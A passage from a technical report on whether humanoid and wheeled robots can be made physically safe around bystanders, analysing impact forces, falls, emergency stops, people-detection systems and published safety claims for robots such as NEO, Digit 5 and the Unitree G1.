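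1X built NEO for homes. Its specification, *NEO*, lists a height of 168 cm, a weight of 30 kg, tendon drives and a soft polymer body. It also lists a hand speed of 8.0 m/s, a running speed of 6.2 m/s and a lifting capacity of 70 kg. Lifting 70 kg takes nearly 690 N, about five times the clamping limit for an adult's chest.

If NEO's hand has an effective mass of 1 kg, the collision model gives a force of about 2,800 N for a blow to an unpadded head at 8 m/s, more than 20 times the 130 N limit. Padding could not reduce the force enough, because a springy pad would have to compress by 40 cm to keep it below the limit. NEO's body therefore does not satisfy premise 2 by itself. It would also need a safety-rated limit on speed near people, which its specification does not include.

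1X also states a head injury criterion below 250, without saying what struck the head or how fast. The claim may well be true, but a value that low would not show that a blow is harmless. In the same collision model, the blow at 8 m/s has a value of only about 100, because it lasts about 7 milliseconds.

The next table lists the main safety claims for both robots. In the last column, "none" means the maker has published no test results with the claim.

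| Claim | Kind of limit | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Sprout weighs 22.7 kg | Physical | None, but a buyer can weigh it |
| Sprout's joint torques are conservative | Not stated | None, and no values |
| Sprout grips with at most 12 N | Ordinary software setting | None |
| NEO weighs 30 kg | Physical | None, but a buyer can weigh it |
| NEO's head injury criterion is below 250 | Not stated | None |
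| NEO's fingers press with up to 45 N | Not stated | None |
| NEO's wrist lasts over 2 million cycles | Concerns wear | 1X reports tests but no data |

The last two claims come from 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026), which also gives gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 for the hands. Videos of the fingers yielding to a hammer and a closing drawer suggest that the fingers are easy to push back, but the videos include no measurement of the force on a person.

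Makers could fill part of this gap cheaply with a test described in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025). The motors support only the robot's weight while an engineer pushes each joint by hand and records torque, speed and acceleration. Fitting a simple equation to the readings separates the joint's friction from the inertia of its rotor and gears.

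## Falls, emergency stops and loss of power

Weak motors and light arms protect a bystander only from contact that the motors cause. Under Premise 3, stopping, losing power and falling must not take the robot above the contact limits either. Most machines meet this requirement easily because they are fail-passive, which means they become harmless when they lose power. A conveyor belt coasts to a halt, and brakes hold a floor-mounted robot arm in place, but a walking robot falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens, calls this difference the "fail-passive gap".

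### Static and active balance

Most wheeled robots balance statically, as a table does. Their centre of gravity lies above the area between their wheels, so they stay upright without power and drop back onto their wheels after a small push. A humanoid has a high centre of gravity, small feet and knees that bend, so its motors have to keep correcting its posture even when it seems to be standing still. ISO's draft standard for balancing robots calls this "actively controlled stability".

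A walking robot can still fall after its joints lock. If a 1.7 m robot with evenly spread mass freezes in mid-step with its centre of gravity 10 cm behind its toes, it will topple forward at any walking speed above about 0.4 m/s. Ding and colleagues explain that a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, and that braking too hard can cause a fall.

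### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises. The last column of the table applies them to a humanoid.

| Stop category | What happens | Effect on a standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | It falls |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled halt, then power goes off | It stands still, then falls |
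| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt and power stays on | It stands for as long as its balance control works |

According to *Stop Category*, a page by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, machine builders may use stop categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, but not category 2. This excludes the only category that keeps a humanoid standing. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's stop to category 1 but leave the classification open. Category 2 seems a better fit, since the power stays on to hold their robot upright.

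A humanoid could perform a true category 1 stop by kneeling or sitting down before its power goes off. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' newest humanoid already drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. But kneeling takes time and working motors, so the robot cannot do it when the battery fails.

Four legs reduce the problem but do not remove it. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for a robot dog, says that the stop button makes all the joints resist movement, so the robot may settle to the floor. The manual tells users to allow a stopping distance of up to about one metre on flat ground. It also warns that the legs do not lock once the power is off and the robot can still slide or roll on slopes, stairs and slippery floors. On a station ramp, a robot dog without power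 could hit someone below it.

### The energy of a fall

In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) collected 126 events involving people and humanoids from research papers, industrial reports and online videos. The most common were a robot falling onto a person (18 events) and blows from an arm or torso (15). These numbers reflect what people chose to film or write about, so they don't show how often robots fall on people in service.

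The physics of a fall is easier to establish. The simplest model treats the robot as a uniform rod of mass m and length L that tips over about its feet. Its centre of gravity drops by half its length, which releases an energy of

E = mgL / 2,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a height of 1.7 m, a 30 kg robot releases about 250 joules and a 70 kg robot about 580 joules. The same robots walking at 0.5 m/s carry only about 4 and 9 joules. The ratio between the two energies is gL / v², which does not depend on the robot's mass. A fall releases 67 times the energy of walking at 0.5 m/s and 17 times that of walking at 1 m/s. A speed limit therefore does very little to reduce the energy of a fall.

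The same model gives the speed of the robot's top. When the top moves at speed v, the rod's energy of rotation is mv² / 6. By the time the top has dropped to a height h, the fall has released mg(L − h) / 2. Setting the two equal gives

v = √(3g(L − h)).

Light and heavy robots of the same height topple equally fast, because mass cancels out of the equation for their speed. The top of a 1.7 m robot moves at about 4 m/s when it has dropped to 1.1 m, roughly the height of a five-year-old, and at about 7 m/s when it reaches the floor. A stone dropped from 1.7 m would land more slowly, at 5.8 m/s.

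When the top of a falling robot strikes a person, the effective mass in the collision is a third of the robot's mass. The next table uses that value in the ISO/TS 15066 collision model for an adult head that is free to recoil.

| Height of the robot's top | Whose head could be there | Speed | Force, 30 kg robot | Force, 70 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | A short adult | 2.4 m/s | 1,600 N | 1,800 N |
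| 1.1 m | A five-year-old | 4.2 m/s | 2,800 N | 3,100 N |
| 0.6 m | A small child sitting on the floor | 5.7 m/s | 3,900 N | 4,200 N |

The forces are 12 to 33 times the 130 N limit for the skull. These figures are rough and may be too low for children, because at a height of 1.1 m the robot's top is moving down faster than sideways, and a child's neck and body keep the head from recoiling downwards.

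In this model, even a 3 kg robot would exceed the skull limit once its top had dropped 5 mm, so making the robot lighter does not bring a fall within the contact limits. A robot that can topple onto someone's head therefore fails premise 3 as it stands. The safety case must either show that the robot does not fall, show that nobody is within reach when it does, or replace the contact limits with a weaker criterion, such as a low risk of serious injury.

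A robot can still hurt someone after it has fallen. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg and warn that it could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it. If the robot is modelled as a uniform rod with one end on someone's chest and the other on the floor, the chest carries half the robot's weight. That is about 150 N for the 30 kg robot and 340 N for the 70 kg robot, both above the 140 N clamping limit for an adult's chest. A robot without power cannot get up, so somebody has to lift it off.

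### What the rod model leaves out

Unlike a rigid rod, a humanoid without power folds at the knees and hips, and friction in its gears absorbs some of the energy, so it may crumple almost on the spot. But a robot that was running when it lost power starts its fall with extra speed, and one on a staircase has further to fall. An outstretched arm can also hit people whom the rod would miss. The speed of the fall depends on how the mass is distributed too. If all of the robot's mass were at its hips, its top would move 15% faster than the rod's.

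The model also covers only the robot's own fall. A person the robot knocks over may hit the floor harder than the robot hit them, as the child dummy did in half of Paez-Granados and Billard's trials. Damaged batteries and wiring are a separate hazard. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and sprayed sparks.

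How long a bystander has to react depends on how the fall begins. A 1.7 m rod starting from rest at a five-degree lean takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor, and its top passes the height of a five-year-old's head after 1.0 second. An attentive adult could step aside in that time, but a toddler or someone facing the other way probably could not.

### The Siemens study

If cutting the power is dangerous, the robot needs a stop that keeps it standing, and the safety case needs an estimate of how often that stop fails. Ding and colleagues looked for the part of such a stop that engineers cannot yet certify. They used a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid 1.3 metres tall, which carried small cubes between two points along a conveyor in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone reaching or stepping through it, guarded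 the open side.

The researchers divide the stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. A light curtain and an emergency-stop button handle detection, and a safety controller evaluates their signals. Both parts use certified components. In a reference design that Siemens published for ordinary machines, a complete stop function of this type fails dangerously about once in 136 million hours, which is better than performance level e requires. The researchers have not yet recalculated this figure for the devices in their cell.

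In the reference design, two monitored switches stop the machine by cutting its power. In the humanoid's cell, the safety controller instead sends a radio message to an ordinary computer on the robot, and the G1's balancing program brings the robot to a standstill. Nobody has established how often this computer or program fails dangerously, so the stop function as a whole has no performance level, however reliable the light curtain and the controller are.

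The researchers tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its cable and stopped the controller itself, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot stopped in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and stayed balanced.

The absence of falls in 12 trials is encouraging but weak evidence, because the true rate of falling could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. The trials also didn't test a failure of the battery, motors or balancing program, any of which would make the robot fall. The researchers plan further trials in which someone interrupts the light curtain while the robot is walking or handling a cube, but they have not yet reported results.

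### How far away people have to stay

A light curtain works only if the robot has stopped by the time a person reaches it. The standard ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard:

S = KT + C.

K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s for walking. T is the time from when the beams are interrupted to when the robot has stopped. C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain undetected. It equals 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

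Ding and colleagues list the delays that make up T.

| Step | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| The input module passes the signal on | 4 ms | 10 ms |
| The safety controller processes it | 15 ms | 40 ms |
| The radio message reaches the robot | 30 ms | 39 ms measured, 192 ms allowed |
| The robot's computer handles the message | 5 ms | 20 ms |
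| The robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300 ms | 1,000 ms |

The radio link has two delay values: the measured delay and the limit set by a watchdog timer, which stops the robot if no valid message arrives within 192 milliseconds. The researchers add up the slowest steps, using the measured radio delay, and give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds. But they also write that the certifiable worst case depends on the watchdog limit, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds. The longer figure is better to use because the slowest communication-loss trial took 1.3 seconds.

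For a curtain that detects 30 mm objects, C is 128 mm, so the required distance is 1.92 metres with the shorter time and 2.16 metres with the longer one. Both exceed the shorter side of the cell. Most of each distance comes from the last step in the table, which nobody can certify.

The formula also does not account for movement of the hazard. A robot walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s covers up to another 0.64 metres before it stops, and if it topples, its head lands up to 1.3 metres beyond its feet. Adding both brings the distance to 4.1 metres, which may fit in a factory but not in a shop aisle. Some people also approach faster than walking pace. A child running at 3 m/s covers 3.8 metres in 1.27 seconds, almost twice the distance the formula allows for.

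### Wheels and wide bases

The most dependable remedy is a robot that does not need power to stand. Static balance also gives the engineer a physical limit to calculate. Take a robot on wheels whose centre of gravity is at height h and whose base extends a distance b beyond it on every side. To tip over the edge of its base, the robot has to raise its centre of gravity by √(b² + h²) − h. On level ground, it cannot do so if it hits a kerb at a speed below

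v = √(2g(√(b² + h²) − h)).

A robot with a base that extends 20 cm and a centre of gravity 40 cm high is safe from tipping at up to 0.96 m/s. With the centre of gravity at 80 cm, the limit drops to 0.70 m/s. The calculation uses only the robot's dimensions and speed, so it holds whatever the balance software does, provided that something reliable limits the speed. It does not cover a robot that swings a heavy arm at the moment of impact, or one with a child hanging from it.

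Pepper, a wheeled humanoid for shops and reception desks, comes close to this design. *Wait for me! Towards socially assistive walk companions* (2019) lists it as 1.2 m tall and 28 kg, with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, and notes that its low centre of mass improves its balance. At top speed it has about 9 joules of kinetic energy. The paper cites an evaluation based on the head injury criterion that rated Pepper's potential for injury as very low, and concludes that this eliminates any risk from an impact. That conclusion is too strong, because the criterion does not measure pressure, clamping or injuries below the neck.

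The rating at least concerns harm to people, as do the crash tests engineers have run with wheeled robots. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes earlier tests in which a 200 kg mobile robot hit a child dummy fixed to a wall at 2 and 6 km/h. Legged robots have no comparable record of crash tests. The studies of their falls discussed below measured damage to the robot and, in one case, the pressure on a floor and a sandbag.

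A wheeled robot that loses power on a ramp will roll away unless its brakes engage automatically. One that balances on two wheels will fall over, just as a walking robot does. Wheels also cannot climb stairs, which is one of the main reasons for building robots with legs.

### Low and light bodies

If a robot has to walk, making it short and light reduces the energy of a fall. *AGILOped* (Ficht, Denninger and Behnke, 2025) presents an open-source research humanoid that is 110 cm tall and weighs 14.5 kg. In the rod model, it releases about 78 joules when it falls, less than a third of the energy released by the 1.7 m, 30 kg robot.

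The robot's low height helps as much as its low weight. Its top falls only 15 cm before reaching the head of a toddler 95 cm tall, and hits at 2.1 m/s. The top of a 1.7 m robot would hit at 4.7 m/s. Even for the smaller robot, the collision model gives a force of about 1,200 N, nine times the skull limit. A child sitting on the floor would benefit less from the robot's small size, because the top would fall further before reaching her.

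When the robot built by Ficht and colleagues detects a fall, it swings its arms out to brace itself and makes its joints yield, then bounces gently on an elastic battery pack. They tested whether it could survive being pushed over and get up again, and it did, but they did not measure what the fall would do to a person. If the motors lose contact with the control software, they receive a shutdown command. This conventional safeguard protects people from wild movements, but it can also cause a fall by leaving the robot unable to hold itself up.

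### Padding for falls

Almost all humanoids have a hard shell. Prather and Keller found only two exceptions among the more than 160 models they surveyed. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues covered the joints and other exposed parts of a 42 kg humanoid with a material that stays flexible in normal use but stiffens within a millisecond of a sharp blow. The stiffening lets a thin layer absorb a lot of energy.

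In the first test, a 5 kg weight fell one metre onto padding samples. It landed at 4.4 m/s, about the speed at which the top of a falling 1.7 m robot reaches a five-year-old's head. A 12 mm layer cut the peak force from 86,800 N to 11,200 N. This shows how much force a thin pad lets through, although the force would be lower on a head, which gives way more than the test equipment does.

On the whole robot, the material protected the machine well. The robot broke after one or two hard falls without the padding, such as a sideways slip, but withstood more than 30 with it, including falls after a sudden loss of power. The padding needs no electricity or software, so it still works fully when the battery is dead, as does a low, light body.

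Two further tests come closer to measuring the danger to a person. The researchers pushed the robot onto a floor covered with pressure-sensitive film, then had its arm hit a sandbag covered with the same film.

| Test | Peak pressure without padding | Peak pressure with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's torso falls on the floor | 12,280 N/cm² | 7,160 N/cm² |
| Robot's arm hits a sandbag | 1,940 N/cm² | 800 N/cm² |

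The padded arm still produced more than twice the highest limit for a brief blow to an adult's chest and seven times the limit for the face. The comparison is rough because a floor and a sandbag don't respond like flesh, and the researchers tested neither a person nor a dummy. Much thicker padding would be impractical, since a springy pad would have to compress by about 40 cm to keep the top of the falling 30 kg robot within the skull limit at a child's height.

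### Controlled falling

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a G1 to break its fall, much as people who trip put out their hands or roll. A small neural network uses the robot's tilt and joint movements to predict, 50 times a second, whether a fall has become unavoidable. If it has, a second network takes control of the joints and tries to land the robot with as little damage as possible.

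In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 1,279 N with SafeFall, 3,138 N when the joints only resisted movement, and 4,036 N when the robot kept trying to walk. The improvement was smaller on the real robot, whose peak impulse (force multiplied by time) was 286 newton-seconds with SafeFall and 367 with resisting joints, a reduction of 22%. The ratio is more informative than the absolute values, because for a 35 kg robot 286 newton-seconds would mean a change in speed of about 7 m/s even after allowing for gravity, more than twice what its centre of gravity would undergo in a simple fall.

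These results concern damage to the robot, not injuries to bystanders. During training, the researchers penalised force on the robot's head and hands at least a thousand times as heavily as force on other parts, partly because the head and hands are expensive to replace. They did not penalise hitting a person, and the network has no camera for detecting people. The robot learned to brace with its elbows and twist its waist 180 degrees, which could drive an elbow into a child standing beside it. A version trained to fall away from people might reduce injuries, but it would need a way to locate them.

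It would also have very little time to steer the fall away from a child. The predictor gives 0.41 seconds of warning before the robot hits the ground. In the rod model, the top of a robot as tall as the G1 drops past the head height of a five-year-old about 0.32 seconds before it reaches the floor, which leaves less than a tenth of a second to act. Different training labels increased the warning to 0.70 seconds but also raised false alarms from 0.06% to 0.16% of stable states.

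The predictor runs 50 times a second, so even a 0.06% false-alarm rate would mean one false alarm every 33 seconds on average if the errors were independent, and each one would make the robot fall. The researchers validated the predictor on simulated walks with many disturbances, so false alarms are probably much rarer in calm walking, and the real robot had none when they pushed it gently. They also warn that SafeFall is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground.

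### Predicting whether a stop will work

It would be better to stop the robot while it can still stay upright. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a trained network to estimate how likely an emergency stop is to succeed from the robot's current state. If the estimate falls below a set threshold, the monitor triggers the stop before success becomes too unlikely.

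To train the network, the researchers recorded a G1 carrying objects from a conveyor and replayed moments from the recordings in a simulator. At each moment they triggered the stop, which brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a set position. They labelled the moment safe if the robot reached this stance without falling or colliding. Most moments are safe and add little to the training, so the researchers sampled more densely where the network's predictions were poor.

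On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but raised false alarms in 30.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, when the floor had higher friction than in training, the share of unsafe moments it recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped over its own feet when it braked. Replacing a shop's smooth tiles with rubber matting could therefore make the monitor miss more unsafe moments without anyone noticing.

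The results are less informative about falls than the monitor's purpose suggests. Sun and colleagues note that in most of the unsafe moments in their simulation, the robot's feet stayed still but its upper body hit something during the stop. The monitor mainly learned where the arms would collide with the equipment. This is useful, but the researchers did not separately report how well the monitor predicts falls, or measure injury to people.

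They claim that the monitor can satisfy the requirements of safety integrity level 2, roughly performance level d, because with a stricter threshold it recognises more than 99% of unsafe moments in simulation. That threshold also makes it reject 38% of the safe ones. More importantly, level d limits dangerous failures per hour, not the share of wrong predictions. If the robot entered one unsafe state an hour, a monitor that missed 0.6% of unsafe states would fail about once in 160 hours, whereas level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Three of the researchers also worked on the Siemens study, which concludes more cautiously that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but cannot by itself support a certifiable failure rate.

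## Where the case must rely on sensing and judgement

Premise 5 requires other measures to cover the hazards that physical limits leave open. Many useful robots leave a large hazard open because they are strong enough to injure people. Digit 5, the humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, lifts 50 pounds (23 kg). To hold a box of this weight between two flat paddles with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a robot has to press on each side with about 220 N, which exceeds the 140 N clamping limit for an adult's chest. The motors produce the same force whether a box or a child is between the paddles, so no physical limit that allows the lift can also prevent the injury.

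Such a robot can work near bystanders only if it uses less speed and force when they are close, so the safety case needs evidence that the robot detects them. Premise 5 also has to cover harms that require no strength, such as a scald from a dropped cup.

### Speed and separation monitoring

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops according to the measured distance to a person. A light curtain is the simplest form, with one distance and one response. With sensors that track people continuously, the robot can slow gradually as someone approaches and resume work once they move away. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites versions that keep a robot arm working while a person is about 20 cm away, as long as the system tracks the person's position throughout.

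If the robot keeps moving when someone is within reach, contact at its reduced speed has to be harmless. The final draft of the installation standard ISO 10218-2 includes a mode in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. The same researchers object that heavy robots exceed the force limits at this speed, and the collision model supports this objection. A 23 kg box that hits a free head at 0.25 m/s produces about 190 N, well above the skull's limit of 130 N.

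A safety case that relies on monitoring must also show that the sensors will detect the person, the software will recognise her, the safety controller will command the robot to slow down, and the robot will do so in time. Engineers have established methods for assessing the controller, but recognition is much harder to assess. Some sites can avoid it. In a warehouse with wide, clear aisles, a laser scanner can stop the robot whenever anything comes within a set distance, so nobody has to show that the scanner can distinguish a person from a trolley. In a shop, the same rule would keep the robot stopped most of the time, because something is nearly always within that distance.

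Agility faces the same problem in busy warehouses. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility explains that a humanoid walking down an aisle must recognise that the thing ahead is a human and "not a stone pillar", then switch off parts of itself.

If people step into the robot's path 20 times an hour, and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure, performance level d's limit of one failure in a million hours allows the robot to miss only one person in 20 million. Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 93.0% at detecting people within one metre. A camera takes many pictures, but the errors in successive pictures are not independent. If they were, seven pictures would reduce a miss rate of 7% to less than one in 100 million. But software that doesn't recognise a child in a dinosaur costume in the first picture may well fail in the next six.

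### From a stop button to Digit 5

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company's safety measures developed. The third generation of Digit at first had only a remote stop button. Agility then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell over if it lost contact with the controller. Next, Agility put a safety controller on board, which can step in after a software bug or a bad decision. Agility also gave Digit a category 1 stop and a pendant that lets staff at the site intervene. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller's safety functions meet performance level d.

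Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, so it put every Digit at a customer's site behind barriers. Digit 5 is meant to work without them. *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Agility's announcement, which says that the robot uses AI and several kinds of sensor to detect people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds that the robot gives visible and audible signals before it moves. The same redesign raised the payload from about 35 to 50 pounds, so Digit 5's safety near people relies on detecting them rather than on limited strength.

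A humanoid can lose power without much danger when it is seated, but it may not be able to sit down before someone reaches it. If sitting down takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time. Near the end of an aisle, shelves may hide a person from the robot's cameras until they are much closer than that.

Sensors outside the robot could detect what is round the corner. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with the safety company FORT Robotics on systems that extend detection beyond Digit's own sensors, and on a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately.

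Digit 5 also has a short record. Ticong (2026) reported in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* that the first deliveries would begin in December 2026 and that wider deployment would follow once Agility had gathered safety data. Koetsier later gave 2027 as the shipping date. Agility's robots had worked more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, but these were earlier models working behind barriers, so those hours provide no evidence of how well Digit 5 detects people.

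### What independent bodies have checked

Agility's strongest outside evidence concerns an earlier version of Digit. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, a laboratory recognised by the US workplace-safety agency evaluated the robot at an online retailer's site, and the robot passed. Such evaluations cover mechanical hazards, electric shock and interaction with people. Agility acknowledges that they apply only to the site where they are done. At this site, the robot worked behind barriers.

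Digit 5 detects people with the help of NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware and software that NVIDIA (2026) announced in June. Its main component is IGX Thor, a computer that runs the AI software for perception. According to a more detailed description by NVIDIA, IGX Thor also contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power supply and clock, which can keep working if the main part of the chip fails. NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable". Safety integrity level 3 is roughly equivalent to performance level e, and "capable" means that the part is good enough for a safety function at that level if everything else in the function is too. The rating covers faults in the chip and mistakes in its design, but not recognition errors by a neural network that is running correctly, such as failing to recognise a crouching child.

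| Item | Status | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Digit at one customer's site | Passed a field evaluation | That site, with barriers |
| Earlier Digit's onboard safety controller | Level d, as Automation World reports | Its safety functions, such as stopping |
| Halos Core, the operating software | Certified to car-industry standards, according to NVIDIA | The software, not a robot that uses it |
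| IGX Thor and Halos for robots | Under inspection by TÜV Rheinland in June 2026 | Readiness for certification |
| Digit 5's detection of people | Announced; final certification still ahead in June 2026 | None reported |

Neither Pearl nor Claims Journal reports a certificate or a detection rate for Digit 5 at its launch in September, so the published evidence does not yet support Agility's statement to McKinsey that it had already solved the problem of working safely around people. An accredited laboratory run by NVIDIA will carry out the first inspection of Digit's software and AI. Because Digit is built on NVIDIA's own parts, the certificate from an outside agency matters more.

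Agility also limits its claim of "cooperative safety", in which robots work at a safe distance from people without barriers, to industrial sites with trained employees. *Built for the Real World* says that shops and homes will need far more advanced technology and more evidence. For AI in safety functions, it proposes that developers measure how well the AI performs, including how reliably the system detects its own failures, and keep checking after deployment in case performance declines. Agility is also promoting these two kinds of evidence in the drafting of the specification ISO/IEC TS 22440.

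### Cameras that can switch protection off

Halos includes a design that uses cameras in the building as well as on the robot. One program tracks people and vehicles, and a second checks whether the images are still good enough to trust. If a lamp fails or steam covers a lens, the second program raises an alarm and the system returns to a safe state. This catches some of the conditions that make AI unreliable, but it might miss others, such as a child in an unusual costume under good lighting.

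NVIDIA's worked example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard sensors wrongly detect the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. When the building's cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the system temporarily mutes the forklift's own safety functions. They come back on when a worker enters. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this concept.

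A building's cameras make a robot safer if they can only stop it, but may not if they can also mute its onboard sensors. Suppose the cameras and the onboard sensors each miss one person in a thousand, independently of each other. If either can stop the robot, it keeps going only when both miss the person, which happens once in a million encounters. If the cameras can mute the onboard sensors, a mistake by the cameras alone is enough, which happens once in a thousand encounters. That may be acceptable in a trailer with one entrance. In a shop that customers enter from several sides, a safety case would be much easier to defend if the cameras could only slow or stop the robot.

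### SaRA-shield

*A General Safety Framework* presents SaRA-shield, a method that allows contact but checks before each movement that any contact would be gentle enough. The AI model may propose any movement. In every control cycle, the shield takes the next short piece of that movement and adds a complete braking manoeuvre to it. It then calculates everywhere the robot's parts and each part of the person's body could be during this time.

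Suppose someone's hand is 50 cm from the robot's gripper, and the robot would travel 10 cm before stopping in 0.2 seconds. In that time, the hand could travel 32 cm at 1.6 m/s. Together they would cover 42 cm, leaving 8 cm for measurement errors, so the robot may move at full speed. If the hand starts only 40 cm away, the two could meet, so the shield compares the energy of the robot's moving part with the threshold for the hand. If the energy is too high, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the shield's check, which is always available because the shield checks one for every movement it approves.

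The threshold depends on whether the robot could clamp the body part. The researchers cite experiments with sharp objects in which serious skin injuries occurred only at speeds 5 to 20 times as high when the struck part was free to move as when it was clamped. A fivefold difference in speed is a 25-fold difference in energy, so treating every contact as clamping would make the robot far slower than necessary. The shield rules out clamping if the gap between the robot and the nearest wall or table is wider than the body part, or if the robot is moving away from that surface.

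The guarantee is only as good as its assumptions, and several of them are doubtful in a shop.

| Assumption | How it could fail in a shop |
|---|---|
| Sensors measure the person's position with a known maximum error and delay | Shelves and other customers hide people. The experiments used a motion-tracking system. |
| No part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | A child runs at 3 m/s |
| The person does not move into harmful contact | A customer walks into the outstretched arm while looking at her phone |
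| The system knows every fixed object that could trap someone | Staff leave a pallet in the aisle |
| Body parts are no thicker than those of 95% of people, unless someone informs the system | One customer in twenty has a thicker chest, and nobody informs the system |
| The robot follows its planned path closely | A walking robot slips |
| A full stop is a safe state | A humanoid falls over |

The assumption about body size at least works in favour of children, because a shield with a limit based on large adults flags possible clamping even in gaps too wide to trap a child. The last two assumptions are reasonable for the arms the researchers had in mind, and would suit an arm on a stable wheeled base.

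SaRA-shield and Digit 5 both depend on detecting people. The shield's advantage is that its developers state the conditions under which its guarantee holds, so a reviewer can test each one. To guard against missing data, a shop could also have the robot assume that someone is within reach unless its sensors show otherwise. The robot would then slow down if a camera broke, but it would still be dangerous if a working camera mistook a child for a cardboard display.

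### Harms that low force does not prevent

A robot with perfect detection and a weak arm can still cause harm through objects and its surroundings. Suppose it presses a blade against a centimetre of skin with 5 N, about the weight of a half-litre bottle of water. If the blade's edge is a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the pressure is 5,000 N/cm², more than eight times the highest limit for a hand.

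Even a robot with a weak arm can exceed the force limits by dropping something. Pearl reports that Digit 5 reaches shelves up to 7.2 feet (2.2 metres) high. A 1 kg tin that slips from that height hits a five-year-old's head at about 4.6 m/s. In the collision model, the force is roughly 1,600 N, 12 times the skull limit.

Some harms involve no movement by the robot. A robot that has shut down in a doorway blocks the way out during a fire, and a 60 kg robot with locked wheels takes about 350 N to push aside, which a person in a wheelchair may not manage. A low or seated robot can trip someone who steps backwards. On stairs, a robot that suddenly moves or beeps can startle a person into missing a step, and the stairs then cause the injury.

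Wen gives the broadest list of such accidents, sorting 126 events into twelve accident modes. The last column of the table covers whether weaker motors would prevent the harm.

| Accident mode | Events | Would weaker motors prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Fall onto a person | 18 | No |
| Blow from an arm or the torso | 15 | Yes |
| Movement after a perception error | 13 | Depends on what the robot does |
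| Crushing or pinching at a handover | 12 | Yes |
| Dropped object or tool | 11 | No |
| Contact with a swinging leg | 10 | Yes |
| Navigation conflict | 9 | A collision perhaps, but not a trip |
| Harm from a tool | 9 | Not if the tool is sharp or hot |
| Startle reaction | 8 | No |
| Unstable load carried with a person | 8 | Depends on whether the load hits or falls |
| Control or power fault | 7 | Not if the robot falls |
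| Mishap at a stop or restart | 6 | Depends on what the robot does |

Weaker motors would clearly help in three modes, which account for 37 events. They would do little or nothing about falls, dropped objects, tools and startle reactions, which account for 46. They might or might not help with the other 43. None of the modes specifically concerns hot liquids, chemicals or blocked exits.

Wen drew on 48 research publications, 15 industry demonstration reports and 63 online videos. He excluded staged and purely promotional videos but accepted footage from manufacturers' channels. He counted an event if something visibly went wrong and led to a hazard, whether or not anyone was injured. The tasks were industrial, such as assembly, inspection and carrying loads with a worker, so bystanders are largely missing. The videos show that at least some of the events happened, but the collection is not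 a register of injuries, and the paper does not say how many people were injured.

It is more useful for identifying warning signs. A slipping grip, an unsteady wrist and a wrong estimate of the object's weight typically came before a dropped object, while an abrupt movement or unexpected restart near an inattentive person came before a startle. In about 73% of accidents, two or more warning signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. That leaves little time to react, because the Siemens robot needed up to 1.3 seconds to stop.

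Wen proposes that a humanoid use these signs to estimate the probability of an accident and become more cautious as it rises. In his example of a robot about to fall on someone, the estimate rises from 12% with one sign to 81% with three. A safety case could not use these percentages as accident rates, because he chose the parameters behind them to demonstrate the method and tested it only in a simulated scenario.

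### A measure for each harm

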